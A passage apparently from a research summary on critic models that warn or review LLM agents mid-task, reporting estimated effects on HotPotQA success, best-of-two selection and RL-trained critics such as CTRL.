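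The researchers also estimated what would happen if the system intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. Success on HotPotQA would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. For MiniMax-M2.1, perfect prediction would turn a loss of about 25 points into a gain of 4. Better prediction could remove most of the harm, but the benefit would remain small because agents seldom recover after a warning.

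Judging an agent's work only after it has finished avoids disrupting it. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would raise success by 6.7 to 11 points, again assuming a perfect judge. Vasudev and colleagues had too few cases to tell whether their critic could choose well between two runs. A code reviewer also works on finished code, so a developer can reject its comment and keep the original.

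Training may also be able to reduce the disruption. Xie and colleagues rewarded their critic, CTRL, for successful revisions, and its advice broke fewer correct solutions after RL than before. Vasudev and colleagues did not use what an agent did after a warning to train their critic, so their results don't show whether RL could teach a critic when a warning will do more good than harm.
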